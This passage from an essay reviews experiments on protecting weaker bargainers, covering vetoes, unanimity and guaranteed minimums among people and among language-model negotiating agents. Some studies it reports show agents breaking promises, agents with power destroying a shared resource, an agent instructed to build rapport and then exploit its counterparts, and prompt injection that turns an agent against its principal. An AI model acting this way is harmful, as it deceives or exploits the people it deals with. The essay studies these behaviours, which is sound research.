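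People with a weak veto can be offered less than people with none. Handgraaf and colleagues used a modified ultimatum game in *Less power or powerless?* (2008) and found that proposers offered less as the balance of power shifted in their favour, but offered more again when recipients had no power at all. The researchers attribute this increase to a change in how proposers saw the situation, because they felt a social responsibility towards someone completely powerless. Recipients did not expect this and preferred a little power to none, because they thought it would bring them more money.

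Suppose W1 can only delay S's project by a week. That may be enough to make S treat W1 as an opponent but not enough to make S fear a refusal. If S behaved like the participants in this study, W1 could do better with no veto. Relying on having no veto would still be risky, because W1 would then depend entirely on S's goodwill. The study therefore suggests that a designer should either give W1 a veto strong enough to make S fear a refusal or look for a different form of protection.

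Weak parties may settle for a symbolic right to object instead of insisting on an effective veto. In *Why Do People Veto?*, Güth and Kovács (2000) measured how much money responders thought their position was worth under three strengths of veto, then had people play the game. Proposers feared the stronger vetoes more, but responders cared only about having a veto, not about how strong it was.

A veto's effect also depends on how much each side loses when it is used. *What limits escalation?* (Fellner and Güth, 2003) changed the game so that after a rejection the proposer keeps a fraction λ of the proposed payoff and the responder keeps 1 − λ. The table shows the payoffs when a responder rejects a proposal of 80 for the proposer and 20 for the responder.

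| Rule | Payoffs after rejection (proposer, responder) | Proposer's loss per unit the responder gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 0, 0 | 4 |
| Suleiman's game, δ = 0.5 | 40, 10 | 4 |
| Suleiman's game, δ = 0.9 | 72, 18 | 4 |
| Fellner and Güth's game, λ = 0.2 | 16, 16 | 16 |
| Fellner and Güth's game, λ = 0.8 | 64, 4 | 1 |

Suleiman's δ changes how much money a rejection destroys, but not how much the proposer loses for each unit of money the responder gives up. Fellner and Güth's λ changes that ratio. Their proposers became greedier when λ was high, meaning that a rejection cost the proposer little. Responders also took some account of λ, but often punished greed however much it cost them. A designer could therefore strengthen W1's veto by letting W1 keep most of its payoff after a refusal, for instance by requiring S to keep paying for work already under way.

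### One veto in a committee

In *Veto power in committees* (2010), Kagel, Sung and Winter studied groups of three in which only one member had a veto. A failed proposal cost the group half the money in one condition and 5 percent in the other. In the Baron–Ferejohn model, the first proposal always passes, and the veto holder's expected share is 43 percent in the first condition and 84 percent in the second.

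In the experiment, committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than committees without one. The veto substantially increased a proposer's power, and players without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the veto player. Miller and Vanberg report in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* that the veto players in this experiment received larger shares whether they or someone else made the proposal. So a veto for W1 would probably help W1, but the delay would hurt everyone, including W2.

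Nunnari tested what happens when the group can reopen its agreements. He recruited 96 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and put them in committees of three, with one member holding a veto. In each round they divided 60 tokens worth $2. A new division needed the votes of the veto holder and one other member, and if it failed, the previous division applied again. After every round the experimenter rolled a die to decide whether the game would continue, with a 3/4 chance of another round in the "patient" committees and 1/2 in the "impatient" ones.

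| | Patient committees | Impatient committees |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the veto holder got at least two thirds | 36% | 43% |
| Rounds in which everyone got at least a quarter | 23% | 15% |
| Chance that a division giving the veto holder two thirds or more lasted another round | 98% | 97% |
| Chance that a division giving everyone a quarter or more lasted another round | 80% | 55% |

The veto holder's average share rose over time, as Nunnari's theory predicts, and once it reached two thirds it almost never fell back. Veto holders typically raised their share by taking tokens from the richer of the other two members and giving some to the poorer one in return for support. In patient committees, they proposed on average to take 15 tokens from the richer member, keep 8 and give 7 to the poorer. In impatient committees, they proposed on average to take 19 and keep nearly 13.

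Near-equal divisions lasted much longer than in the equilibrium that Nunnari tested, where they break down in the next round. At the rates in the table, about half of the near-equal divisions in patient committees would last three more rounds, as would about a sixth of those in impatient committees. The experiment could not show whether they would survive for long, because games were expected to last only four rounds in patient committees and two in impatient ones.

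The votes give little evidence that equal divisions survived because weak players protected each other, as Diermeier and colleagues and *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* predict. A player who wanted to protect the other weak player would be less willing to back a proposal that took money from that player. In patient committees, the other player's gain or loss had no detectable effect on these votes. In impatient committees, people were more likely to support the veto holder when the other weak player got less. Perhaps equal divisions lasted because many people thought them fair, but a weak agent should not assume that another weak agent will defend it.

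### Majority and unanimity

Miller and Vanberg compared majority rule with unanimity among 48 students at Oxford. The students divided £20 in groups of three, with new partners in each of 15 periods. Everyone wrote a proposal and voted on all three, and the computer then picked which one counted. If that proposal failed, the group lost 10 percent of the money. At the end, the experimenters paid the students for one period drawn at random.

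In the first round, 87 percent of proposals passed under majority rule and 70 percent under unanimity. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Miller and Vanberg warn that their test may overstate its significance because it treats repeated decisions by the same people as independent.

Some of the extra delay under unanimity was inevitable, since three people are less likely to agree than two. But individuals were also more likely to reject low offers, probably because no later proposal could pass without them, whereas under majority rule the next one might leave them out. When offered about 30 percent, roughly the least a selfish player should accept, responders refused 64 percent of the time under unanimity and 48 percent under majority rule. Under both rules, they accepted about 90 percent of higher offers.

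Students who rejected offers under unanimity may have gained little by holding out. In 22 cases, a student rejected a first-round proposal that the computer then picked to count. The rejected offers averaged 28 percent, and the same students' offers in the next round averaged 32 percent. If the 32 percent refers to the money left after the delay, it equals 28.8 percent of the original sum, almost the same as the offers they had rejected.

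Unanimity also protected each member without losing much money to delay. A failed first proposal cost 10 percent of the money, so first-round failures lost about 3 percent on average under unanimity and about 1.3 percent under majority rule. In the last ten periods under majority rule, 78 percent of proposals gave one member nothing, so each person had roughly a one-in-four chance of being offered nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave everyone at least 30 percent. An agent that could not survive a round with nothing would be better off under unanimity, despite the larger loss from delay. If each failure cost half the money, the same failure rates would lose 15 percent under unanimity and 6.5 percent under majority rule, and the choice would be harder.

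Under majority rule, the students learned to exclude each other over time. About half the proposals in the first period were equal three-way splits, but fewer than 15 percent were in the last ten periods. By then most proposers gave one partner around 40 percent, left the third person with nothing and kept around 60 percent, which is less than the 70 percent that theory predicts. Fair offers persisted only under unanimity, where a selfish proposer would make almost the same offer.

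*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) found that unanimity added the same delay, compared with majority rule, in small and large groups. Larger groups also more often failed to agree under either rule. The experiment did not support Buchanan and Tullock's expectation that unanimity would become especially costly as groups grow.

In an experiment by Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman, letting people talk eliminated costly delay under unanimity and made the divisions more equal. Under majority rule, it made proposers more powerful, because potential partners used the discussion to undercut each other. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) describe the experiment in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, each second of discussion raised the chance that the game would end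 without a proposal. People talked for longer under unanimity, so that rule may have moved some of the delay from voting to discussion.

Holdout seems to be less of a problem among people than in theory. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let players commit in advance to rejecting certain proposals. Responders did so, but less than the theory predicts. However, Vollstädt (2011), in *Power Asymmetry and Escalation in Bargaining*, found more escalation, meaning repeated rejections that waste money, when one of two bargainers had more power. Encouraging people to take the other side's perspective did not reduce it.

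### When a good fallback hurts

A guarantee that pays W1 when talks fail helps W1 under unanimity, because the others need its consent. Under majority rule, the others can respond by reaching a deal without W1's vote.

Miller and colleagues studied both effects. In their experiment, three people divided 100 tokens. After each failed proposal, there was a one-third chance that bargaining would end and each person would receive a disagreement payoff known in advance. The table gives the average payoffs that their model predicts in equilibrium when everyone is selfish and equally likely to propose.

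| Disagreement payoffs | Predicted under unanimity | Predicted under majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |
| 0, 20, 40 | 13.3, 33.3, 53.3 | 42.6, 33.5, 23.9 |
| 0, 0, 60 | 13.3, 13.3, 73.3 | 37.5, 37.5, 25 |

In the last row, the player who would get 60 if the talks failed expects 73.3 under unanimity and only 25 under majority rule. Under majority rule, the other two always choose each other because they would have to offer this player more for its vote, and it can't block an agreement that gives it nothing.

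People behaved roughly as the model predicts, but the effects were weaker. The player with the highest disagreement payoff earned the most under unanimity. Under majority rule, the others included that player in their coalitions significantly less often. This led to a significantly lower average payoff for that player only when the disagreement payoffs were 0, 0 and 60. Coalition partners also shared more equally than the model predicts.

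Unanimity made agreement harder in this experiment too. Proposals failed very often, and the gap between the two voting rules was wider than in earlier experiments, especially when the disagreement payoffs differed. Some people rejected offers even though doing so clearly cost them money. One possible reason is that unequal disagreement payoffs can support two ideas of fairness. A player who gets nothing without a deal may want an equal split, while a player who gets 60 without one may want 60 first and then a share of the rest.

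An earlier experiment supports the idea that people treat a fallback as an entitlement. In Daniel Diermeier and Sean Gailmard's 2006 study, bargaining ended after a single proposal. Responders were more willing to accept an offer when the *proposer* had a high disagreement payoff, which should not matter to a selfish responder. If people generally react this way, a guarantee may help W1 as a proposer by making its demands look reasonable, even though the guarantee makes W1 a less attractive partner for others.

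A guarantee that applies when talks fail works well with a veto. If a majority can bind W1, the guarantee must also limit what the majority may impose. Otherwise, the guarantee may give S and W2 a reason to leave W1 out.

### Guaranteed minimums

When two people can transfer money to each other, the Nash solution implies that adding 10 to one side's disagreement payoff raises its agreed payoff by 5. Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich tested this in *How Sensitive Are Bargaining Outcomes to Changes in Disagreement Payoffs?* (2013). They varied the disagreement payoffs from game to game, and both bargainers knew them. Agreements moved in the predicted direction but by much less than predicted, both when the two sides made simultaneous demands and when they bargained freely.

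Threats and protection would both matter less among people than the formulas suggest, because many people are drawn to an equal split whatever the fallbacks are. In the earlier example in which S and W divide 65, S's power to ruin W lowers W's payoff from 30 to 17.5. If people responded to fallbacks only half as strongly as theory predicts, the threat would lower W's payoff by about 6 instead of 12.5, and a guarantee that protected W from ruin would restore only about 6.

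A legal minimum can instead do more than theory predicts. In *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages* (2006), Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder set up a laboratory labour market in which participants acting as firms offered wages and participants acting as workers stated the lowest wage they would accept. Workers demanded more after a minimum wage was introduced, and many demanded more than the minimum. When the experimenters removed it, workers' demands stayed higher than they had been at the start, so firms had to keep paying more.

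The minimum apparently changed what workers saw as fair. An offer at that wage might have looked generous before the law, but afterwards it was the lowest the firm could legally make. So although a ban on giving W1 less than 20 changes nothing in the Nash model, it might lead a human W1 to insist on 30 and refuse deals that would have helped them.

Both experiments take the floor as given, but *Choosing Justice* (1992), by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, describes experiments that tested whether people would choose one. Groups of five students discussed rules for distributing income before they knew their own incomes. They considered four rules: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average with a guaranteed floor, or maximize the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. Most groups chose to maximize the average with a floor. Hardly any chose to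 maximize the lowest income, the rule closest to the one the philosopher John Rawls had expected people in this position to choose.

Each student in the groups that chose a floor might have ended up poor, so the floor was a form of insurance. In the case of S and W1, however, S already knows that it is strong. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results therefore support writing floors into the rules early, before the parties know who will need them, but provide little evidence about whether a strong party would agree to one later.

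*Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023) tested whether people stand by such a choice. Laura Weidinger and colleagues ran five studies with 2,508 participants, who chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow when it helped members of a group. People who did not know their own position were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst-off member first. They were also more likely to keep to their choice after they learned their position and had a selfish reason to change it. Choosing early may therefore still influence people once they know their own interests, though a choice in a game is much easier to honour than one in business or politics that requires a real sacrifice.

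### Stakes, students and assigned roles

The sums in these experiments were small. *On expectations and the monetary stakes in ultimatum games* (Hoffman, McCabe and Smith, 1996) notes that the pot in published ultimatum experiments was typically no more than $10. A person can reject $2 from a $10 pot out of pride. Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) reported on ultimatum games in villages in northeast India with pots worth up to several months' wages. At those stakes, responders almost never rejected even low offers. This matters for vetoes because the agents that most need protection are often those that refusing would hurt most. The willingness to punish greed that Fellner and Güth found may disappear when the responder's livelihood is at stake.

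Students are also an unusual group. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares ultimatum offers by farmers in Kenya with offers by students in the United States. Sixty percent of the farmers offered at least 40 percent of the money, compared with 11 percent of the students. Offers below 40 percent were much more likely to be rejected in the farmers' community, so even a selfish farmer might have offered 40 percent. The value of a veto therefore depends on local expectations about when people will use it.

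Chance usually decided who held power in the laboratory. Nunnari's computer, for instance, assigned vetoes at random. People who owe their advantage to luck may feel awkward about using it. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found in 1994 that proposers who had earned their role by doing well in a quiz offered less than those who got it by chance. Companies and governments generally believe they earned their position, so they may be less restrained than the students were.

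For these reasons, the exact percentages are a poor guide to bargaining outside the laboratory. Comparisons between two rules are more reliable, because the same sort of people faced the same small stakes under both. One such comparison, the finding that unanimity adds delay, is fairly secure because it appeared in several experiments with different designs. The finding that powerless people can receive more than people with a little power is more likely to vary with the setting, because it depends heavily on how proposers feel about a stranger.

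The same distinction helps predict how AI agents will behave. Fairness norms push people towards equal divisions, but Nunnari's veto holders still increased their share round by round, and Miller and Vanberg's proposers still learned to leave one person out. Agents that care only about their principals' payoffs have no such norms to restrain them, so they may do both faster. But an agent has no obvious reason to feel responsible for a powerless counterpart, or to treat a former minimum wage as the fair wage. An agent that learned to imitate people may do so anyway, but its developer can train it to stop.

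People and artificial agents could differ most in how they reject offers. Anger makes a person's threat to reject an unfair offer believable. A purely selfish agent has no anger, so its veto in the ultimatum game would give it almost no bargaining power. But its principal could instruct it to refuse any offer below 40 percent and let the other side verify the instruction. The agent would then carry out the threat more reliably than any of Chlaß and Miettinen's responders.

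## Experiments with AI agents

An agent instructed to refuse anything below 40 percent has a credible veto, but whether it gets more than 40 percent still depends on how well it bargains. Researchers have begun to measure this skill in agents built on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The agents usually divide imaginary money, but in a few experiments they have traded real goods on people's behalf.

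### The cost of a weaker agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a second-hand market that AI agents ran for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Each employee had a budget of $100 and told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. A Claude agent then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone, and the employees swapped the goods afterwards. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

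Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel and honoured the deals from only one. In two markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants did not know how the markets differed.

| What Anthropic measured | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
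|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price received as seller, all four markets | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer, all four markets | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

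The average item cost $20.05, so the effects in the two rows covering all four markets are 12 or 13 percent of the price. They may be a much larger part of the gain from trade. If a seller would accept $15 and the buyer would pay $25, a difference of $2.50 is a quarter of the $10 they have to share. In one of the much larger gaps, a seller got $65 for a broken folding bike with an Opus agent and $38 from the same buyer with a Haiku agent. However, the agents chose their own trades, so Opus agents may have found better opportunities as well as bargaining better.

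People with the weaker agent hardly noticed the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants gave deals made by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. When participants ranked their results from the four markets, 17 of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance. A moderate preference could go undetected among 28 people, and ratings of unfairness in opposite directions could average out to about 4. Still, a principal who sees nothing wrong with a deal will not veto it, complain to a regulator or pay for a better agent.

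Telling an agent to bargain hard did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports a more controlled follow-up, in which employees from six offices each brought a book to give away. After a five-minute chat about each employee's taste, Claude agents traded the books on the employees' behalf. Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

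Anthropic found that the book exchange fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals, a problem separate from bargaining. Participants ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61 percent of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. A public service that gave everyone an equally capable agent would also need to find out what each person wanted.

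Other experiments give different estimates of the gap. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 percent more in retail negotiations than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. A single mistake can cost far more. One buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and the agent committed to paying $900. A spending limit that the agent could not override would have prevented this, however strong the seller's agent was.

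Zhang and colleagues studied the gap in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models and up to ten agents at a time. More capable agents took more from weaker ones but also increased the total gain, so a weak agent may end up better or worse off against a strong one. Suppose two equal agents would split a gain of 10, getting 5 each. If a stronger agent replaces one of them and raises the gain to 14, the other gets 5.6 when the stronger agent takes 60 percent, but only 4.2 when it takes 70 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that the shift from fair to exploitative play occurs within the range of current leading models.

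The agents played three games: dividing items, negotiating a treaty and deciding jointly how to spend a budget. Treaty bargaining stayed more stable than the other two when agents differed in capability. A designer might therefore be able to protect a weak agent by changing what the agents negotiate about, but would first have to know which feature of the treaty game made it more stable.

Yale University has analysed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to find out which does best and why. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the university's announcement named neither the models nor the winner, so it does not help estimate the gap between the models' results.

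### When the more capable agent does not win

Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, simulated this kind of trade in 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer was told how much demand to expect. The agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory. When delay was costly, the agents lost 21 to 34 percent of the largest possible gain to it.

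More capable models created more value, but the company that made the model better predicted how that value was divided. When both sides used the same model, the buyer's average share of the gain was 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the companies' best models negotiated with each other, Google's took 67 percent of the gain as buyer and 48 percent as seller, while Qwen took 27 percent as seller. Under a power measure based on general capability, the Qwen model would count as strong, so its principal would get no protection when selling, the role in which the model did worst.

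Within one company's range of models, capability did help. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share in negotiations between two GPT-5-mini agents rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent. This restriction could therefore help a weak agent, but it shifted results for some of Google's models in the sellers' favour.

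The agents' stated patience had the largest effect, accounting for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain. A small firm that urgently needs a deal could therefore gain by telling its AI agent to bargain as if the firm were much more patient than it is. However, each agent in the experiment knew the other's stated patience and had no reason to doubt it. A real counterpart might suspect a bluff, and the firm would still suffer the full harm of any delay.

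The weakest models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of their negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-range models and zero for the best ones. Liang and Xu conclude that firms using weak models need an automated check on profits. Such a check sets a floor at the disagreement point, so it would protect an agent from its own mistakes but not from threats.

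Agents can also fail to use an advantage. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house, with each model playing both buyer and seller. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The researchers gave strong parties good alternatives and little time pressure, and weak parties the opposite. The table shows median prices when the buyer's position was neutral and the agents had details of the house and its neighbourhood.

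| Model | Price with a strong seller | Price with a weak seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 |

The seller's strength made no difference with three of the models, and with o4-mini the weak seller got the higher price. Ignoring an outside option can be sensible, because in Binmore and colleagues' bargaining model it matters only if it is better than staying in the negotiation. Time pressure should have mattered, though. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but four small models are a narrow basis for that claim, and the larger experiments contradict it.

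An agent that overlooks its own leverage accidentally protects its counterpart, but its developer can train it to notice that leverage. A weak agent that overlooks a threat is in a riskier position. If W1 held out for 31.7 because it ignored S's power to ruin it, it would do well if S was bluffing but lose everything if S carried out its threat.

Knowledge of the other side is another advantage that models use badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour and warranty. The researchers gave one side, both or neither a summary of what the other valued most. The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the summary. But when only the seller had it, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side did. The sellers with the summary gave what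 the buyers wanted without asking for enough in return.

Limiting what S may learn about W1 could hurt W1 instead of protecting it. In this experiment, such a rule would have hurt the buyer, at least when the buyer had no information about the seller. However, the result came from one Qwen model, with a replication on a DeepSeek model, and a better strategist could use the same information to find the worst terms W1 would accept. Cosentino and colleagues also found that the final terms depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the agents valued. Letting the weaker agent propose the first price might therefore help it and would be easier to arrange than a limit on information, but the experiment did not test this.

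More reasoning does not reliably produce better deals either. In the car sale, agents that had to state what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer did not reach more efficient agreements. Zhang and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget did not consistently improve bargaining results. If that holds generally, a marketplace operator who wants evenly matched agents should pay more attention to which models the agents use than to how long each may reason.

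### Warm and ruthless agents

Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues invited people from over 40 countries to write instructions for AI agents, then had the agents negotiate with each other. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on more than 180,000 of these negotiations. Warm agents did better on every main measure, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves.

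GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it did badly even at claiming value for itself. Suppose an agent takes 80 percent of the gain but closes only half its deals. It averages 40 percent, less than an agent that takes half the gain and nearly always closes. The other side averages just 10 percent, so walking away punishes the ruthless agent but also considerably reduces the other side's own gain.

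These agents did use their ordinary veto, but it gave them less protection from an agent called "Therapist 2.0". Its designer told it to build rapport like a therapist and then use what it learned to extract as much value as possible. It reached agreements, claimed a good share and left its counterparts satisfied. A weak agent has little reason to reject an offer from a counterpart it likes, so a guaranteed minimum may protect it better than a veto in such cases.

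The competition's results seem to conflict with Project Deal, where aggressive instructions had no clear effect. But Project Deal made a much cruder comparison, between participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining and those who had not, whereas the competitors designed and refined whole strategies. The winner, "NegoMate", prepared for each negotiation by analysing its goals, ranking the issues and deciding when to walk away. People who can write such instructions may gain an advantage even if everyone has the same model.

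### One agent with more power

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, studied power that comes from an agent's position rather than its skill. All four agents ran the same model, but one had a stronger position. The agents share a pool that starts at $120 and lasts up to 12 rounds. Each round they take money from the pool, and what they leave doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses. Each agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of the total left in the pool before doubling.

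An agent that takes another 3 therefore gains 1 from its own withdrawal but loses 0.75 because less remains in the pool, for a net gain of 0.25. Each of the other agents loses 0.75. The pool survives if the agents together take no more than half of it each round, which is 15 each when it is full.

Borah compared a game between equals with three unequal ones. A *boss* chooses after seeing what the other three agents have taken, but like them may take at most 30. A *king* also chooses last and may take everything that is left. In the third unequal game, only the king sees the size of the pool, and may lie about it to the others. The table combines the results for six models, which each played every version five times.

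| Game | Games that lasted all 12 rounds | Average rounds survived | Average total payoff | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal agents | 27 of 30 | 11.5 | 912 | 0.90 |
| One boss | 14 of 30 | 8.2 | 625 | 0.62 |
| One king | 7 of 30 | 4.5 | 308 | 0.40 |
| One king who may lie | 4 of 30 | 3.8 | 260 | 0.35 |

Across all eleven models that Borah tested, survival fell by up to 87.3 percent and total payoff by up to 73.5 percent compared with the game between equals. Efficiency is the total the agents took divided by 720, the amount they could take over 12 rounds without shrinking the pool. This measure is a little misleading, because a group that took nothing would score zero even though it would earn 1,440, the highest possible total payoff.

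The kings often hurt themselves too. If the other three agents take a total of 60 from a full pool, a king that takes the remaining 60 earns 20 and ends the game. A king that takes nothing earns 15, and the pool is full again in the next round. If the others keep taking 60, the king can take nothing for 11 rounds and the remaining 60 in the last, earning 185 in total. GPT-4o's kings played roughly this way in the games where the pool survived, taking little at first and a large share in the final round. With GPT-4o-mini, the pool collapsed almost at once.

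Many of these dominant agents destroyed a resource that would have made them better off, whereas S never had to carry out its threat. A limit on their power could therefore have helped everyone. The boss and the king both act last, but the boss may take at most 30, and the pool survived twice as often under a boss. This suggests that such a limit can help preserve the pool, although the agents' role names also differed, which may have influenced the models.

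A cap of 30 is still too high to keep the pool safe. If the others take 15 each and the boss takes 30, the pool falls from 120 to 90 and then to 30, and the next round exhausts it. A cap of 15 for every agent, which Borah did not test, would make a full pool impossible to deplete.

The weaker agents could not veto the king's decision, bargain with the king or leave. The experiment therefore shows how these models use unchecked power, but not whether they would behave better if others could resist.

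### Contracts that help the weaker player

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing protection for weaker agents. Two agents, Red and Blue, cross a small board of coloured squares. To move onto a square, an agent gives up a chip of the same colour. Nearly all of Red's chips are red, and nearly all of Blue's are blue. An agent that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and otherwise gets nothing. On the 40 unequal boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs at least one red chip.

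In the basic version, the agents can promise to pay for some of each other's moves, but nothing forces them to do so, so Blue could pay for Red's move and get nothing back. Across all the boards, the agents broke an average of 32 percent of these promises. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the smaller of two Qwen models.

The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game, listing the squares each would pay for. A computer program made the payments. On the unequal boards, the contracts raised Blue's average score by 68 percent and did not significantly change Red's. Blue's position on the board was as weak as before, but Blue could now rely on Red's promises.

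Two other kinds of contract were less helpful. In one, a separate model reread the agents' conversation on each turn to decide whether their agreement covered a move. On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 46 percent of games with this kind of contract, compared with 61 percent with no contract and 79 percent with the automatic contract. These contracts often covered too few squares, and the agents cited them as a reason to refuse further trades they still needed.

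The third kind of contract let the agents trade points instead of payments for squares, and it often produced very unequal deals. On 39 percent of the unequal boards, only one agent received any points from the other. Red did especially well when it made take-it-or-leave-it offers, gaining an average of 7.4 points from the contract. By contrast, 49 percent of the contracts about squares on unequal boards had each agent pay for the same number of squares. Limiting what a contract may cover can thus protect a weak agent without any rule about shares, but it may also prevent a deal if the strong agent wants compensation that only points could provide.

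Blue's gain may also depend on Red's lack of skill. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models missed ways for Red to profit from its position and settled for balanced terms. A more strategic Red might refuse a contract that brought it nothing. Each agent played against a copy of itself, so the experiment did not test whether contracts would protect a weak model from a more capable one. Most models also played each board only once with each type of contract.

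### Vetoes, floors and thresholds

None of these experiments compares the same unequal agents with and without one of the four protective devices. Such trials may exist elsewhere. Evidence about contracts, caps and walking away only partly substitutes for them.

In 2023 Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues ran an early negotiation game with vetoes, in which six language-model agents negotiated over a building project. A deal needed the consent of at least five agents, including the project's proposer and the party funding it. These two powerful parties therefore had vetoes, while a group that the project might harm could be outvoted. The game mainly tested whether models could reach an agreement and how they coped with greedy or disruptive agents. It did not show whether giving a vulnerable group a veto would have protected it, or at whose expense.

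Guaranteed minimums also lack a direct test. Liang and Xu left out safeguards such as profit checks to observe the models' own behaviour. Their results show how many bad contracts a check would have rejected, but not whether the agents would then have found a better deal or failed to agree. A minimum guaranteed when talks fail would need a separate test, because in theory it helps a threatened agent much more than a ban on low agreements does.

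A check outside the agent also helps against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions make an agent act against its principal. Anthropic warns that this could be a problem in markets for AI agents. An agent following such instructions might give up a veto, but it could not give up a minimum that somebody else enforced. An experiment could test this fairly easily by trying to trick the weaker agent into signing a deal below its minimum.

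The experiments also didn't test using a power measure to trigger protection. Ratings and model size predict some differences in bargaining results, but they can be badly misleading, as they were for the Qwen seller. The stronger agent in these studies had no reason to hide its ability, so the results don't show how well a measure would work once protection depended on it.

Asymmetric thresholds have the least evidence, since Project Deal, the supply-chain negotiations and the board game all relied on agreements between two parties. A useful test would have a capable agent, S, and two weaker agents divide 100 under majority rule, under unanimity, and under a rule that requires all three votes only when S takes more than 36.7. The test would also need to allow side payments, because without them S and one of the weaker agents, W1, might stay within the limit only because they had no way around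 it.

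## The record of human institutions

Company law has used an asymmetric threshold for decades. Most listed companies have a controlling shareholder, who owns enough shares to decide ordinary votes alone. Suppose a founder owns 60 of a company's 100 shares and wants to sell the company a building worth 20 million for 30 million. She gains 10 million as the seller and loses 6 million through her 60% stake in the company, so she ends up 4 million richer and the other shareholders 4 million poorer. In an ordinary vote, her 60 shares would be enough to approve the deal. A *majority-of-the-minority* rule excludes those shares, so the deal needs the votes of more than 20 of the other 40.

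This rule avoids some of the problems that weakened the threshold for S, W1 and W2. S could win W1's vote by giving it W2's share. The founder can't easily divide the other shareholders like this, because all shares of the same class normally receive the same dividend, and a shareholder she pays privately no longer counts as independent. It is also fairly easy to tell which terms might favour her, since she is on both sides of the deal. Holdout is still possible, because a fund that buys 20 of the 40 outside shares can block a good deal until the founder improves the terms.

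### Delaware's retreat from the shareholder vote

Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies. Before 2014, its courts generally applied a strict test, called entire fairness, to a controlling shareholder's deals with the company. The defendants had to show that both the price and the process were fair. If independent directors or the outside shareholders had approved the deal, the burden of proof moved to the plaintiff, but the test stayed the same.

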